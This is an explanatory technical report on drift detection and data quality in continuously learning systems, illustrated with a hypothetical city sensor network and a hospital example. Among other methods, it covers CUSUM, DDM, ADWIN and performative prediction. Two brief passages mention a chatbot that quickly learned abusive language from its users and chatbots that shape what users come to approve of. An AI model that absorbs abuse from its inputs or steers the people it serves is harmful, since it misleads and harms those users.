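# Data quality and drift in systems that learn continuously from real-time input

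## How systems learn from live data, and what can go wrong

Developers train most machine-learning models once on a fixed set of examples, test them, and then use them unchanged. In continuous learning, the model keeps updating during use from the records it receives. These records form a data stream, arriving one after another with no fixed end, often faster than people can check them. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) lists fraud detection, patient monitoring, industrial maintenance and environmental monitoring among the applications whose data shift while the system runs. A model that keeps learning can adapt to these shifts, but it can also learn from incorrect records.

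### A network of air-quality sensors

A city might measure nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from traffic, with 1,000 low-cost sensors on its lamp posts. Each sensor outputs a voltage that varies with nitrogen dioxide, but also with temperature, humidity and other gases. A calibration model converts the voltage and weather readings into a concentration in parts per billion (ppb). To learn the conversion, the model needs the true concentration, which only a few expensive reference stations measure. It learns by comparing those stations' measurements with readings from sensors placed beside them, and the city then applies it to all 1,000 sensors.

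The hypothetical city uses ordinary equipment. Low-cost sensors make dense urban monitoring possible, but their readings drift over time and differ between devices (Sengupta, Bush and colleagues, 2026, *A temporal deep learning framework for calibration of low-cost air quality sensors*). In New York, Hojeily, Covert and colleagues (2025, *A Network Calibration Approach Improves the Accuracy and Long-Term Stability*) kept one sensor package beside reference instruments for 16 months and used its records to calibrate packages at 38 sites. They fitted their models afterwards, using data from the whole period. The hypothetical city instead updates its model as the data come in.

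### One turn of the learning cycle

At nine in the morning, a sensor sends a record containing a voltage, a temperature and a humidity reading. The model predicts 31 ppb, and the city publishes the figure. The system then queues the record because its label, the true outcome, has not arrived yet. If the sensor stands beside a reference station, the station delivers a checked value the next day, say 27 ppb. The system logs an error of 4 ppb and adjusts the model to predict a lower figure for similar records. No label ever arrives for a sensor on an ordinary lamp post, so its records cannot train the model in this way.

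Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, point out that there are thus two streams, one of records that need a prediction and a later one of records with their labels. Researchers commonly score models by "test-then-train", in which the model predicts each record, receives the label at once and learns from it before the next record. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, note that labels rarely arrive this quickly in practice. A bank learns of a fraudulent payment when the customer disputes it, and a hospital learns at the follow-up visit whether a treatment worked. Read and Žliobaitė go further and argue that fast, automatic and reliable labels exist only in forecasting, where the label becomes available once the predicted time arrives. The reference stations are nearly an exception, but only for the sensors beside them.

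When labels take $L$ steps to arrive, the newest labelled record a model can learn from at time $t$ dates from $t-L$, while its predictions concern the present, as *DT-GOL* (2026) sets out formally. This gap does little harm as long as conditions are stable. D’Elia, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Drift Mitigation in Low-Cost Air Quality Monitoring Networks*, faced this problem with nitrogen dioxide sensors near Naples. In the fourth week, an alarm indicated that conditions had changed. Data from after the alarm would be best for a new model, but collecting them meant another week of readings outside the European uncertainty limit of 25%. The researchers therefore also tried updating on data from the week of the alarm, which mixed old and new conditions.

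### How often to update

Read and Žliobaitė distinguish three ways of learning. An online learner updates after every labelled record and doesn't store old ones. A batch-incremental learner updates at intervals from a store of recent records. In batch learning, developers train a complete model and later replace it, perhaps once a year.

Two numbers describe most update schedules: the interval between updates, $\tau$, and the number of past records used in each update, $\ell$. By time $t$ the system has processed about $(\ell/\tau)\cdot t$ training records, counting repeats. If one sensor beside a station supplies a labelled record every hour, a daily update on the last 30 days has $\tau=24$ and $\ell=720$, so each record is used in training 30 times. Shorter intervals bring in new information sooner. Using more past records in each update makes the model more stable but keeps outdated records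 in the training data longer.

Read and Žliobaitė argue that fast updating matters less as a model accumulates experience. Right after a complete change, the model has only the first new record to learn from, but by the thousandth, each record adds little and can wait for a nightly batch. They also consider instant updating dangerous where someone may interfere with the data, and cite a chatbot that Microsoft shut down within hours of launch because it had quickly learned abusive language from its users. Updating in batches at least leaves time to inspect the data first. Instead of following a fixed schedule, a system can update when a drift detector, a procedure that monitors the stream for change, raises an alarm.

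### Drift

Write $P_t(X,Y)$ for the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and outcomes $Y$ at time $t$: in the sensor network, how often each combination of raw signals and true pollution occurs. Drift is a difference in that distribution between two times a distance $w$ apart:

$$P_t(X,Y)\neq P_{t+w}(X,Y)$$

If $P(X,Y)=P(Y\mid X)\,P(X)$ has changed, at least one of its two factors must have changed. Real drift is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, the relation between inputs and outcomes. Virtual drift is a change in $P(X)$, the mix of inputs, while that relation stays the same. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) illustrates both with a reader of news. The drift is real if the reader loses interest in politics and responds differently to the same article, and virtual if the newspapers print more sport while the reader's tastes stay the same.

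Virtual drift can cause errors even though the correct boundary between classes has not moved, because the model may have learned only part of that boundary. Awad and Sengar hold that a system may not need to respond to virtual drift, since the boundary is unchanged, but *CaDrift* (2026) gives the example of a car recogniser trained only on sunny days. What counts as a car is the same in snow, but the training data included no cars in snow. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) uses the term "expansionary" virtual drift for inputs from such unfamiliar regions.

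The two kinds of drift can also occur together. Hojeily and colleagues trained their fine-particle model on data that excluded the weeks in June 2023 when Canadian wildfire smoke covered New York. The highest concentration in the training data was 45.6 micrograms per cubic metre, but the reference instruments measured over 350 during the smoke, so the inputs were far outside the training range. The relation between sensor readings and actual concentrations probably changed too, since the optical sensor is sensitive to particle composition, and smoke differs from ordinary city particles. The calibrated sensors read 22% too low on average, and their typical error rose from 14% to 24% of the mean concentration.

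Drifts differ in timing as well:

- Sudden drift happens at one moment, as when shopping habits changed with the arrival of COVID-19.
- In gradual drift the old and new patterns coexist, and the new one takes a growing share. While customers move from cards to mobile wallets, each payment still follows one habit or the other.
- Incremental drift has no such mixture. A single pattern moves in small steps, like a slowly warming climate.
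- Recurring drift brings back an earlier pattern. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) uses the example of public transport on weekdays and weekends.

Researchers disagree about whether seasonal changes count as recurring drift. Khan and Sadaoui include them, whereas Read and Žliobaitė use "drift" only for changes nobody could foresee, which excludes a hot summer. In practice, whether the seasons cause drift for a model depends largely on its inputs. A model that receives the date can learn seasonal changes as part of one stable relation between its inputs and the outcome, provided it has been trained on data from every season.

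### What good data means in a stream

Data quality is fitness for use, and it has several dimensions. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) takes its definitions from the international standards body ISO. Accuracy is how closely a value represents the true one. Completeness is the share of expected values that are present. Consistency is freedom from contradiction. For example, if one sensor measures nitrogen dioxide alone and another measures it together with ozone, a nitrogen dioxide reading higher than the combined reading is suspect. Timeliness is how soon a record becomes available after the event. The standards treat "currentness", whether data are the right age for their purpose, separately.

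Most of the ISO measures are ratios, the number of items that meet a requirement divided by the number that should. These are easy to calculate, but Jung and colleagues stress that the standards give no method for deciding whether a given value is accurate. A stream also has no finished data set to score, so *Stream DaQ* (2025) defines quality over successive time windows, which produces a stream of scores that also needs monitoring.

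A dataset can be nearly complete and still be unrepresentative. The 1,000 sensors should send 24,000 hourly records a day. If 25 sensors in a valley where pollution collects send nothing all day, 600 records are missing. Completeness is still 97.5%, but the remaining data no longer represent the city. Representativeness is a quality of the whole dataset, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for the training data of high-risk systems, which must also be as complete and free of errors as possible.

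The labels have to be representative too. A three-week sample covers only one season, even if every record in it is accurate. Hojeily and colleagues recomputed their models with training periods of 3 to 72 weeks. The average bias changed markedly between 3 and 10 weeks and approached its minimum only with 40 to 70 weeks of training data, depending on the pollutant.

### Four causes that look alike

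Suppose nitrogen dioxide readings in one district rise by 10 ppb over a month. At least four different stories fit.

| What happened | Example | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| The world changed | Roadworks send lorries through the district | Warn residents and let the model learn |
| The instrument or pipeline changed | Sensor filters wear out, or new software alters a unit | Repair the fault and set the affected records apart |
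| Someone supplies false data | A campaigner against the lorries sends invented readings | Block the source and undo what the model learned from it |
| The model changed what the network records | Drivers avoid streets marked as dirty on the city's map and crowd into this district | Allow for the map's influence before learning from the readings |

The second row is a measurement fault, the third is data poisoning, and the fourth is a feedback loop. Each can change the recorded distribution and therefore count as drift under the formal definition.

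More careful analysis of the readings will not always separate them. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, proves this for the first two. Let the received value be

$$y_t=x_t+b_t+n_t$$

where $x_t$ is the true quantity, $b_t$ the instrument's bias and $n_t$ random noise. If the true quantity jumps by $a$, then $y_t$ jumps by $a$. If the bias jumps by $a$, exactly the same happens to $y_t$, with the same noise. The two cases produce identical distributions, and no test on $y_t$ alone can do better than chance. The same algebra covers a forger who adds $a$ to the readings.

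Telling sensor faults from genuine changes takes outside knowledge. Physics is one source. If the true quantity cannot change by more than $\rho$ per reading, a jump larger than $m\rho$ within $m$ readings must have another cause. Slow changes stay below that limit. Klymenko inserted 2,942 faults and genuine changes into simulated signals, and of the 207 slow sensor drifts the method detected, it attributed only 2 to the instrument and 176 to a change in the process. With a second channel that measured the rate of change independently, it attributed 198 of 213 correctly. That channel was immune to the simulated faults, but one cannot expect the same of a second cheap sensor of the same make and age.

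A wrong diagnosis matters more when the model learns from it. In New York, most nitrogen dioxide sensors more than 300 days old read too high, some by about 50%, which is consistent with their built-in ozone filters wearing out. If the sensors beside the reference stations had aged in the same way, a continuously learning model would learn from the stations' measurements to correct the excess. That correction would make the reading too low if the model applied it to a sensor with a fresh filter.

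### The system's accuracy and its operators' beliefs

Bad data and drift can affect both the accuracy of the system's pollution figures for 1,000 places and the accuracy of what its operators believe about its performance. The operators cannot observe the true error across the city, so they estimate it from labelled records, which arrive late and come from a few sites. If ten sensors stand beside reference stations, the measured error describes only 1% of the network. It could stay at 3 ppb while the error at the other lamp posts climbs to 8 ppb.

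A drift alarm may alert an operator that something has changed before there are any labels to show whether the model has got worse. Read and Žliobaitė note that drift can leave a model's error unchanged or even reduce it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) observes that research on detecting drift does not address whether the evidence behind decisions is still sufficient afterwards.

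Measured accuracy and true accuracy can move in opposite directions. If the reference stations develop a common fault and report 20% too little nitrogen dioxide, the measured error jumps at first, although the model is as good as it was the day before. The model then learns from the faulty labels, its estimates fall by 20% across the city, and the measured error returns to normal. The operators conclude that the system has recovered, although all its estimates are now too low.

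## What can be proved about tracking and detecting change

Using more past records makes a system more stable but also includes more outdated data, and in simple cases one can calculate how many records best balance the two. Statisticians have also proved how quickly a drift detector can identify a change, and that some changes do not affect the data it receives, so it cannot detect them.

### The length of memory

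Suppose a sensor reports nitrogen dioxide once an hour. Each reading is the true concentration plus independent random noise with variance $s^2$, and the true concentration rises by $d$ every hour. The system estimates the current concentration by averaging the last $W$ readings, which reduces the variance of the noise to $s^2/W$. But the average describes the middle of the window, about $W/2$ hours ago, and the concentration has since risen by about $dW/2$. The expected squared error combines the two:

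$$E(W)\approx \frac{s^2}{W}+\left(\frac{dW}{2}\right)^2$$

As the memory gets longer, the noise term shrinks and the lag term grows. The sum is smallest where its derivative, $-s^2/W^2+d^2W/2$, equals zero:

$$W^*=\left(\frac{2s^2}{d^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

With $s=10$ ppb and $d=0.1$ ppb per hour, the best memory is the cube root of 20,000, or about 27 readings. Noise then accounts for two thirds of the squared error and lag for the rest, and the typical error is about 2.4 ppb.

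Shortening the memory to 5 readings raises the typical error to 4.5 ppb, nearly all of it noise, and lengthening it to 200 raises the error to 10 ppb, nearly all of it lag. The lag is harder to spot on a chart because the estimate is smooth but stays 10 ppb too low, whereas noise makes the estimate jump about visibly.

The best window length depends on how fast the measured quantity changes. If the concentration rose eight times as fast, the best window would be four times shorter and the typical error would double. In practice nobody knows $d$ in advance, and it rarely stays constant. Sudden drift is worse for a fixed window. After a jump of 20 ppb, the 27-reading average is still about 10 ppb wrong half a window later, because half of its readings predate the jump.

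Ideally, a system would learn from many past records while conditions are stable and from only recent ones just after a change. It can come close to this by discarding old records only when a drift detector raises an alarm.

### Page's cumulative sum

The oldest detectors come from factory quality control. In the 1920s and 1930s, Shewhart's control charts raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside fixed limits. A small but lasting shift seldom pushes any single measurement that far, so in 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements, a method now called CUSUM (cumulative sum).

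CUSUM needs two probability distributions, $f_0$ for normal readings and $f_1$ for readings after the change. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the rule for updating the score $C_n$ when reading $x_n$ arrives:

$$C_n=\max\left\{0,\;C_{n-1}+\log\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right\},\qquad C_0=0$$

The logarithm is positive when the reading is more probable under $f_1$ and negative when it is more probable under $f_0$. The system raises an alarm once the score exceeds a threshold $h$. Without the floor at zero, a long normal period would build up a large negative total, and evidence of a change would first have to cancel it.

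For example, suppose the city wants to detect a lasting rise of 5 ppb using a sensor whose noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 ppb. A reading $z$ ppb above normal adds $0.05z-0.125$ to the score. A reading 12 ppb above normal raises the score from 0 to 0.475. The next reading, 4 ppb below normal, lowers it to 0.15, and one 9 ppb below normal returns it to 0. Each reading lowers the running sum by 0.125 on average before the change and raises it by the same amount afterwards, so the score then climbs.

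That average gain after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how easily they can be distinguished from data. When the mean of a Gaussian shifts by $\mu$ standard deviations, the divergence is $\mu^2/2$, and here $\mu=0.5$.

The threshold sets the trade between false alarms and delay. With threshold $h$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $e^h$ readings. An operator who wants at least $\gamma$ readings can therefore set $h=\log\gamma$. Since the score climbs by the divergence $K$ per reading after a change, the delay is roughly

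$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\log\gamma}{K}$$

For $\gamma=1{,}000$, about six weeks of hourly readings, the threshold is 6.9 and the delay is about 55 hours. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 18 hours. Halving the shift to be detected, from 5 ppb to 2.5 ppb, quadruples the delay to about 220 hours. Because $e^h$ is only a lower bound, simulation usually gives a somewhat lower threshold that meets the same target.

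*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between detection delay and false alarms with a simulated sequence whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500. The shift is too small to see in a plot of the readings. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected it 60 readings after it occurred. With a threshold of 1, CUSUM would have reacted sooner, but it raised a false alarm at reading 112.

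Under the same assumptions, no detector can have a delay much below $\log\gamma/K$ when $\gamma$ is large, and CUSUM reaches this limit. CUSUM's worst-case delay is also exactly the smallest possible at every false-alarm rate, but its average delay is not always the shortest. In a simulation by Halme and Koivunen, a method that adds up the evidence for every possible starting time of the change, instead of using only the most likely one, detected late changes faster.

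These proofs assume independent readings and known distributions. Hourly pollution readings are far from independent. A high value at eight is usually followed by a high value at nine, so one busy morning can look like several separate pieces of evidence. The assumption of known distributions is easier to relax. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) covers readings with a limited range and an unknown distribution, where "normal" means only that the average stays at or below some value. The lower limit keeps its form, but $K$ becomes the divergence from the most similar distribution that still counts as normal. The paper also gives a detector that reaches this limit.

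Limiting false alarms across a large network further increases the detection delay. If each of the city's 1,000 sensors had its own detector with $\gamma=1{,}000$, the operators could receive a false alarm every hour. Limiting the whole network to one a day requires $\gamma=24{,}000$ for each detector, which raises the delay for a 5 ppb shift from 55 to about 81 hours.

### The Drift Detection Method

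CUSUM can monitor any sequence of numbers, including a model's errors. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), monitors only the errors of a classifier, whose predictions are either right or wrong. DDM does not need a description of the change in advance.

After $i$ labelled records, DDM calculates the share of wrong predictions, $p_i$, and its standard deviation, $s_i=\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$. While conditions are stable, a learning model's error rate should fall or level off. DDM therefore stores the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the moment when $p_i+s_i$ was lowest, and compares the present with them:

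- At $p_i+s_i\geq p_{\min}+2s_{\min}$ it gives a warning, and the system begins to store records.
- At $p_i+s_i\geq p_{\min}+3s_{\min}$ it raises the alarm, and the system trains a new model on the records stored since the warning.

If the error falls back after a warning, DDM treats the warning as false and the old model stays.

Suppose a model gets 90 of its first 900 records wrong, and this is its best point so far. Then $p_{\min}=0.10$ and $s_{\min}=0.01$, so the warning level is 0.12 and the alarm level is 0.13. If the world then changes and the model gets 30% of new records wrong, the overall error rate rises slowly because it still includes the 900 old records. On average, the warning comes after about 47 new records and the alarm after about 99. The replacement model starts with the roughly 50 records between the warning and the alarm.

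By the same arithmetic, if the model had been stable for 9,000 records instead of 900, the alarm would take about 290 new records, because the longer history dilutes the new errors. The alarm is therefore slowest for models that have worked well for a long time. Khan and Sadaoui describe a later variant, the Early Drift Detection Method, which tracks the average distance between successive errors. It reacts better to gradual drift, but noise triggers more false alarms.

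Gama and colleagues describe DDM's two levels as 95% and 99% confidence. Those figures hold for a single comparison, but DDM makes one after every record, so they do not give the rate of false alarms over months of use. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (Komiyama, Fouché and Honda, 2021) lists DDM among the detectors without a performance guarantee.

### Adaptive windows

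*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) addressed both the choice of memory and the missing guarantee. Its algorithm, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent values between 0 and 1, such as a model's errors. It lengthens the window with every new value and shortens it when the older and newer parts differ enough.

At each step ADWIN considers the ways of splitting the window into an older part of $n_0$ values and a newer part of $n_1$. If the averages of the two parts differ by at least $\varepsilon_{\text{cut}}$, it discards old values and checks again. The threshold is

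$$\varepsilon_{\text{cut}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4}{\delta'}},\qquad \frac1m=\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1},\qquad \delta'=\frac{\delta}{n_0+n_1}$$

Here $\delta$ is the confidence parameter, the user's accepted risk of a false cut at each step. Dividing it by the window length accounts for the many splits that ADWIN tests. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded values is likely to differ from its expected value.

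For two halves of 500 records each and $\delta=0.002$, $m$ is 250 and $\delta'$ is 0.000002, so the threshold is $\sqrt{14.5/500}$, or about 0.17. If the model was wrong on 10% of the older half, ADWIN cuts the window once the model is wrong on about 27% of the newer half.

If the true average has stayed constant throughout the window, ADWIN makes a cut at any given step with probability at most $\delta$. If the window can be split into an older and a newer part whose true averages differ by more than twice the threshold (0.34 in the example), ADWIN discards the older part with probability at least $1-\delta$. For gaps between 0.17 and 0.34, ADWIN may well make the cut, but this is not guaranteed.

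Komiyama and colleagues found a gap in the original proof, which treats the window length as fixed even though it depends on earlier cuts and therefore on the same random data. They repaired the proof by bounding the error for every window that could arise in a stream of $T$ records, using $\delta=1/T^3$. With this repair, the detector needs a larger difference to signal a change. For a stream of 10,000 records, their slightly different threshold requires two halves of 500 records each to differ by about 0.33.

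Their repaired analysis also bounds ADWIN's error in tracking a changing average. In a stable stream, the total error over $T$ steps grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $M$ sudden changes of any size, it grows no faster than about $\sqrt{MT}$, because a jump too small to trigger a cut adds little error. If the average moves by at most $d$ per record, the window tends to grow to a length of order $d^{-2/3}$, and the error per step is of order $d^{1/3}$. These are the same powers of $d$ as in the memory trade-off above, so ADWIN comes close to the best fixed memory without being given the speed of the drift.

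Because of that generality, ADWIN needs many records to detect a change. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 10% to 15%. At $\delta=0.002$, ADWIN needs about 6,850 records from before the change and as many from after it before the gap of 0.05 crosses the threshold. Even with a much longer stable history to compare against, it needs about 4,000 new records. A CUSUM designed for exactly this change would need about 560 for $\gamma=1{,}000$. The comparison is rough because the two guarantees differ, but it indicates how much prior knowledge of the change reduces the number of records needed.

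### Drift that only labels reveal

DDM needs labels, and so does ADWIN when it monitors errors. Most of the city's sensors never receive labels, so its operators might prefer to monitor the raw signals, which can work for virtual drift. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) prove in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* that a stream is free of drift if and only if its data are statistically independent of time. A detector can therefore test whether the inputs depend on when they arrived.

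Real drift may leave no such trace. Low-cost nitrogen dioxide sensors often react to ozone as well. If traffic falls while ozone rises by just enough to keep the distribution of all the sensors' signals the same, the distribution of the model's estimates also stays the same, although the air now contains less nitrogen dioxide. Any statistic calculated from the signals has the same distribution before and after the change.

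Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, states this limit for uncertainty scores, which estimate how likely each prediction is to be wrong. Such scores seem to offer a way round missing labels, because a model might become less certain when conditions change. But a fixed formula calculates them from the inputs, so they cannot contain more information about a change than the inputs do. Let $V$ be the total variation distance between the inputs before and after, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any event. Then

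$$\text{balanced accuracy}\leq\tfrac12(1+V)$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of changed cases and the share of unchanged cases that the detector classifies correctly. If the inputs do not change at all, $V=0$ and the best detector achieves 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Averaging the scores of more records cannot help in that case. At $V=0.1$ the limit is 55%.

Sanderink tested the bound on a standard set of images. Averaging uncertainty scores over 10,000 images separated distorted images from normal ones well, with an AUROC of 0.955. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a changed case higher than an unchanged one, and 0.5 is chance. When only the labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500. Sanderink also tested uncertainty scores from a model that ranked shares, using historical data for up to 100 American shares connected with AI. The scores identified the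 ranking's bad days with an AUROC of only about 0.55. Monitoring how the ranking had actually performed worked better, with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.80 depending on the method.

Detecting this kind of drift requires outcomes, but detection can still fail if there are too few of them or if the change is too small for any of the detectors above.

### Why the error rate is an unreliable alarm

Even when labels are correct and arrive promptly, a model's error rate does not reliably track drift. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer conclude that monitoring a model's loss, its average penalty for wrong predictions, is unsuitable for detecting drift in general. An earlier paper, *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022), explains that this is because the loss of a fixed model and the best possible model can each change while the other stays the same.

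Suppose a model predicts whether pollution will exceed a legal limit, and is wrong 5% of the time in calm weather and 15% of the time in wind. If windy hours increase from 20% to 60% of the total, its error rate rises from 7% to 11%. The relation between inputs and pollution has not changed, and there may be no better model.

Suppose instead that half the records come from the harbour and half from the centre. The model is wrong on 20% of harbour records and on none from the centre. After a change in shipping and traffic, it is wrong on none from the harbour and on 20% from the centre. The overall error rate is 10% in both periods, so DDM and ADWIN have no change in it to detect. Retraining on the new data might remove most of the errors in the centre.

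Whether drift requires a different model also depends on the type of model. For two-class problems, Hinder and colleagues prove that a new model is needed exactly when real drift occurs, provided the family of models is flexible enough to approximate any relation and the loss is the squared error of predicted probabilities. For less flexible models, one can occur without the other. For example, if a sensor's response is curved at high concentrations, the best straight line through readings from clean days differs from the best line through readings from polluted days, even though the response itself has not changed. Virtual drift can therefore make old data harmful to a linear regression. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods do not have this problem in the theory, so their users need not discard old records after virtual drift.

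Error-based detectors can still be useful. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer consider the loss a reasonable signal for deciding when to update a model if the aim is to keep its predictions accurate. But the loss is a poor signal of whether the monitored process, its surroundings or the sensors have changed.

### The wait for labels

Detectors that need labels cannot react to a change before the first label from after the change arrives. If labels take $L$ days, the detector needs $N$ labelled records from after the change, and $r$ labels arrive per day, then

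$$\text{time to alarm}\approx L+\frac{N}{r}$$

A hypothetical hospital model makes 100 predictions a day. Outcomes become known after 30 days, and only for one patient in ten. If the error rate rises from 10% to 15%, the CUSUM from the earlier example needs about 560 labelled records, which take 56 days to accumulate, so the alarm comes about 86 days after the change. By then the model has made 8,600 predictions under the new conditions, with about 430 more errors than at the old rate. A better algorithm could shorten the 56 days spent accumulating records, but not the 30-day wait for outcomes.

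Late data also worsen tracking when no alarm is involved. If every reading in the memory example arrived 24 hours late, the average would describe a moment about $W/2+24$ hours ago. The best memory would fall from 27 readings to about 17, because further lag would now add more to the error, and the typical error would rise from 2.4 to about 4.1 ppb.

Early, incomplete outcomes can shorten the wait. The share-ranking model predicted returns over 20 trading days, so a monitor that used only complete outcomes was at least 20 trading days behind. Sanderink also scored the predictions on the part of the return that was already known. On the market changes under study, a monitor using these scores raised its alarm a median of 25 trading days earlier than a slow-moving average of complete outcomes. Whether this works elsewhere depends on how well the early outcome predicts the final one, since a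 payment that nobody has disputed after a week, for example, may still turn out to be fraudulent.

### Faults and real changes

Once a detector raises an alarm, the operators need to know the cause. Klymenko's proof that equal jumps in the true value and in an instrument's bias produce identical readings rules out an answer from the readings alone. Bayes' rule shows what the operators are left with:

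$$\frac{P(\text{fault}\mid y)}{P(\text{real}\mid y)}=\frac{P(y\mid \text{fault})}{P(y\mid \text{real})}\times\frac{P(\text{fault})}{P(\text{real})}$$

If a fault and a real change are equally likely to produce the readings $y$, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the odds after seeing the readings equal the odds before. Suppose that in any month a sensor has a 2% chance of developing a fault that raises its readings by 10 ppb, and the air around it has a 1% chance of a lasting 10 ppb rise. When the readings rise by 10 ppb, a fault is twice as likely as a real change, and another year of readings at the new level would not alter that.

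A second sensor on the same lamp post can help distinguish a real change from a fault, but only to the extent that the two sensors' faults have different causes. If only one sensor rises, it is probably faulty, since both sample the same air. If both rise by 10 ppb and their faults are independent, the chance of two simultaneous faults is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, against 1% for a real change, so a real change is 25 times as likely. If there is also a 1% chance that a shared cause, such as a software update, shifts both sensors by that amount, the odds drop back to about even.

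A measurement on site with a calibrated instrument could also distinguish between the explanations, as could other information from outside the readings, such as metadata recording that both sensors received new software on the day of the jump.

Labels do not remove the problem, because reference stations can develop faults too. If a station's values fall relative to the signals of the sensor beside it, the station may be faulty, or the sensor may be reacting to some other gas, which would be real drift. Both explanations can fit the same pairs of signals and labels. The model should ignore the new labels if the station is faulty, but learn from them if the sensor's response has changed.

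## When a system shapes the data it learns from and is judged by

Most of the drifts and faults described so far start outside the model. In a feedback loop, the model's own predictions change its later data, as when drivers avoid the streets that the city's map shows as dirty. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. Recommendations, for example, influence what people buy. A chatbot that learns from its users' approval is in a similar loop, since its answers affect what they come to approve of.

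Sometimes people make predictions in order to change the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes American school districts that predict each pupil's chance of graduating and help those whose chance is low. If the help works, those pupils graduate and the predictions look wrong.

### A loop with one number

Suppose 30% of a certain group of patients suffer a complication if they receive no extra care. A model predicts their risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk prompts care that lowers the complication rate by half a point. If the prediction is $p$, the rate becomes

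$$r(p)=30-0.5\,p$$

The hospital starts with a prediction of 0%, so nobody receives extra care and 30% of the patients have complications. The retrained model predicts 30%. This prompts extra care, which cuts the rate to 15%, so the next model predicts 15%. Now the patients receive less care, the rate rises to 22.5%, and the model after that predicts 22.5%. The next prediction is 18.75%, and the predictions eventually settle at 20%, because a prediction of 20% prompts just enough care to lower the rate from 30% to 20%.

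Each retraining moves the prediction to the other side of 20, at half the previous distance. Whether the predictions converge like this depends on how strongly the rate responds to them. If each predicted point lowered the rate by a full point, the predictions would alternate between 0 and 30 forever. If it lowered the rate by 1.5 points, retraining would leave a prediction of 12 unchanged, but predictions starting from any other value would move away from 12 and end up alternating between 0 and 30, because a rate cannot fall below zero.

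Smaller updates can stabilize such a loop, so an online learner that takes small steps can be stable where complete retraining is not. Suppose the response is 1.5 points, but the model moves only halfway from its old prediction to the newly observed rate. Starting from 0, it predicts 15, 11.25 and 12.19 before settling at 12.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues generalise this to models with many parameters. Let $\theta$ be the parameters and $D(\theta)$ the distribution of records that results from using that model. Each retraining finds the model with the lowest expected loss $\ell$ on the records $Z$ that its predecessor produced:

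$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own records returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the records' distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. The loss must curve upwards by at least $\gamma$ everywhere, and $\beta$ limits how quickly its slope can change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. With squared error in the hospital example, $\gamma=\beta$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, so this factor is 0.5, which matches the halving above.

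If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. With a limited number of records, the proof requires $\varepsilon$ to be below half the limit and shows only that retraining gets close to the stable model.

Fixed cut-offs, which are common in practice, break the condition because a tiny change in the prediction can determine whether a patient receives care. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) notes that hospitals often reserve limited help for patients above a set score, such as 10 on the LACE index, which predicts readmission. Suppose every patient with a predicted risk of at least 20% receives care that lowers the true risk from 30% to 10%. A prediction of 30% triggers the care, so the hospital observes a rate of 10%. The retrained model then predicts 10%, the care stops, and the rate returns to 30%, so no prediction in this example is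 stable.

People can also respond to a model by changing its inputs. In a simulated credit market, Perdomo and colleagues let loan applicants alter details such as their number of open credit lines to lower their predicted chance of default without changing their actual chance. The convergence condition covers this kind of response too.

### A stable prediction can still mislead

At the stable point of 20%, the hospital's predictions match its records perfectly, but the risk without extra care is still 30%. If a manager mistakes 20% for the risk without extra care and withdraws that care, complications will rise by half.

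The stable model also doesn't necessarily have the lowest error on the records it produces. In the hospital example, a prediction of 27.5% gives the lowest average squared error, 0.149, compared with 0.160 for the stable prediction. The extra care it prompts lowers the actual complication rate to 16.25%, so the prediction overstates the risk by about 11 percentage points. Its error is still lower because complications become rarer, and rare outcomes are easier to predict. Optimising accuracy therefore favours predictions that make outcomes more predictable, whether or not they help anyone.

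Here the steering happens to reduce complications, but it can also do harm. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss is well behaved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where these conditions do not hold and retraining converges to the model with the highest loss on its own records.

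A drift detector can easily misread these loops. When the first retrained model predicts 30% and the hospital observes 15%, the change counts as real drift. The usual response is to retrain, which continues the loop.

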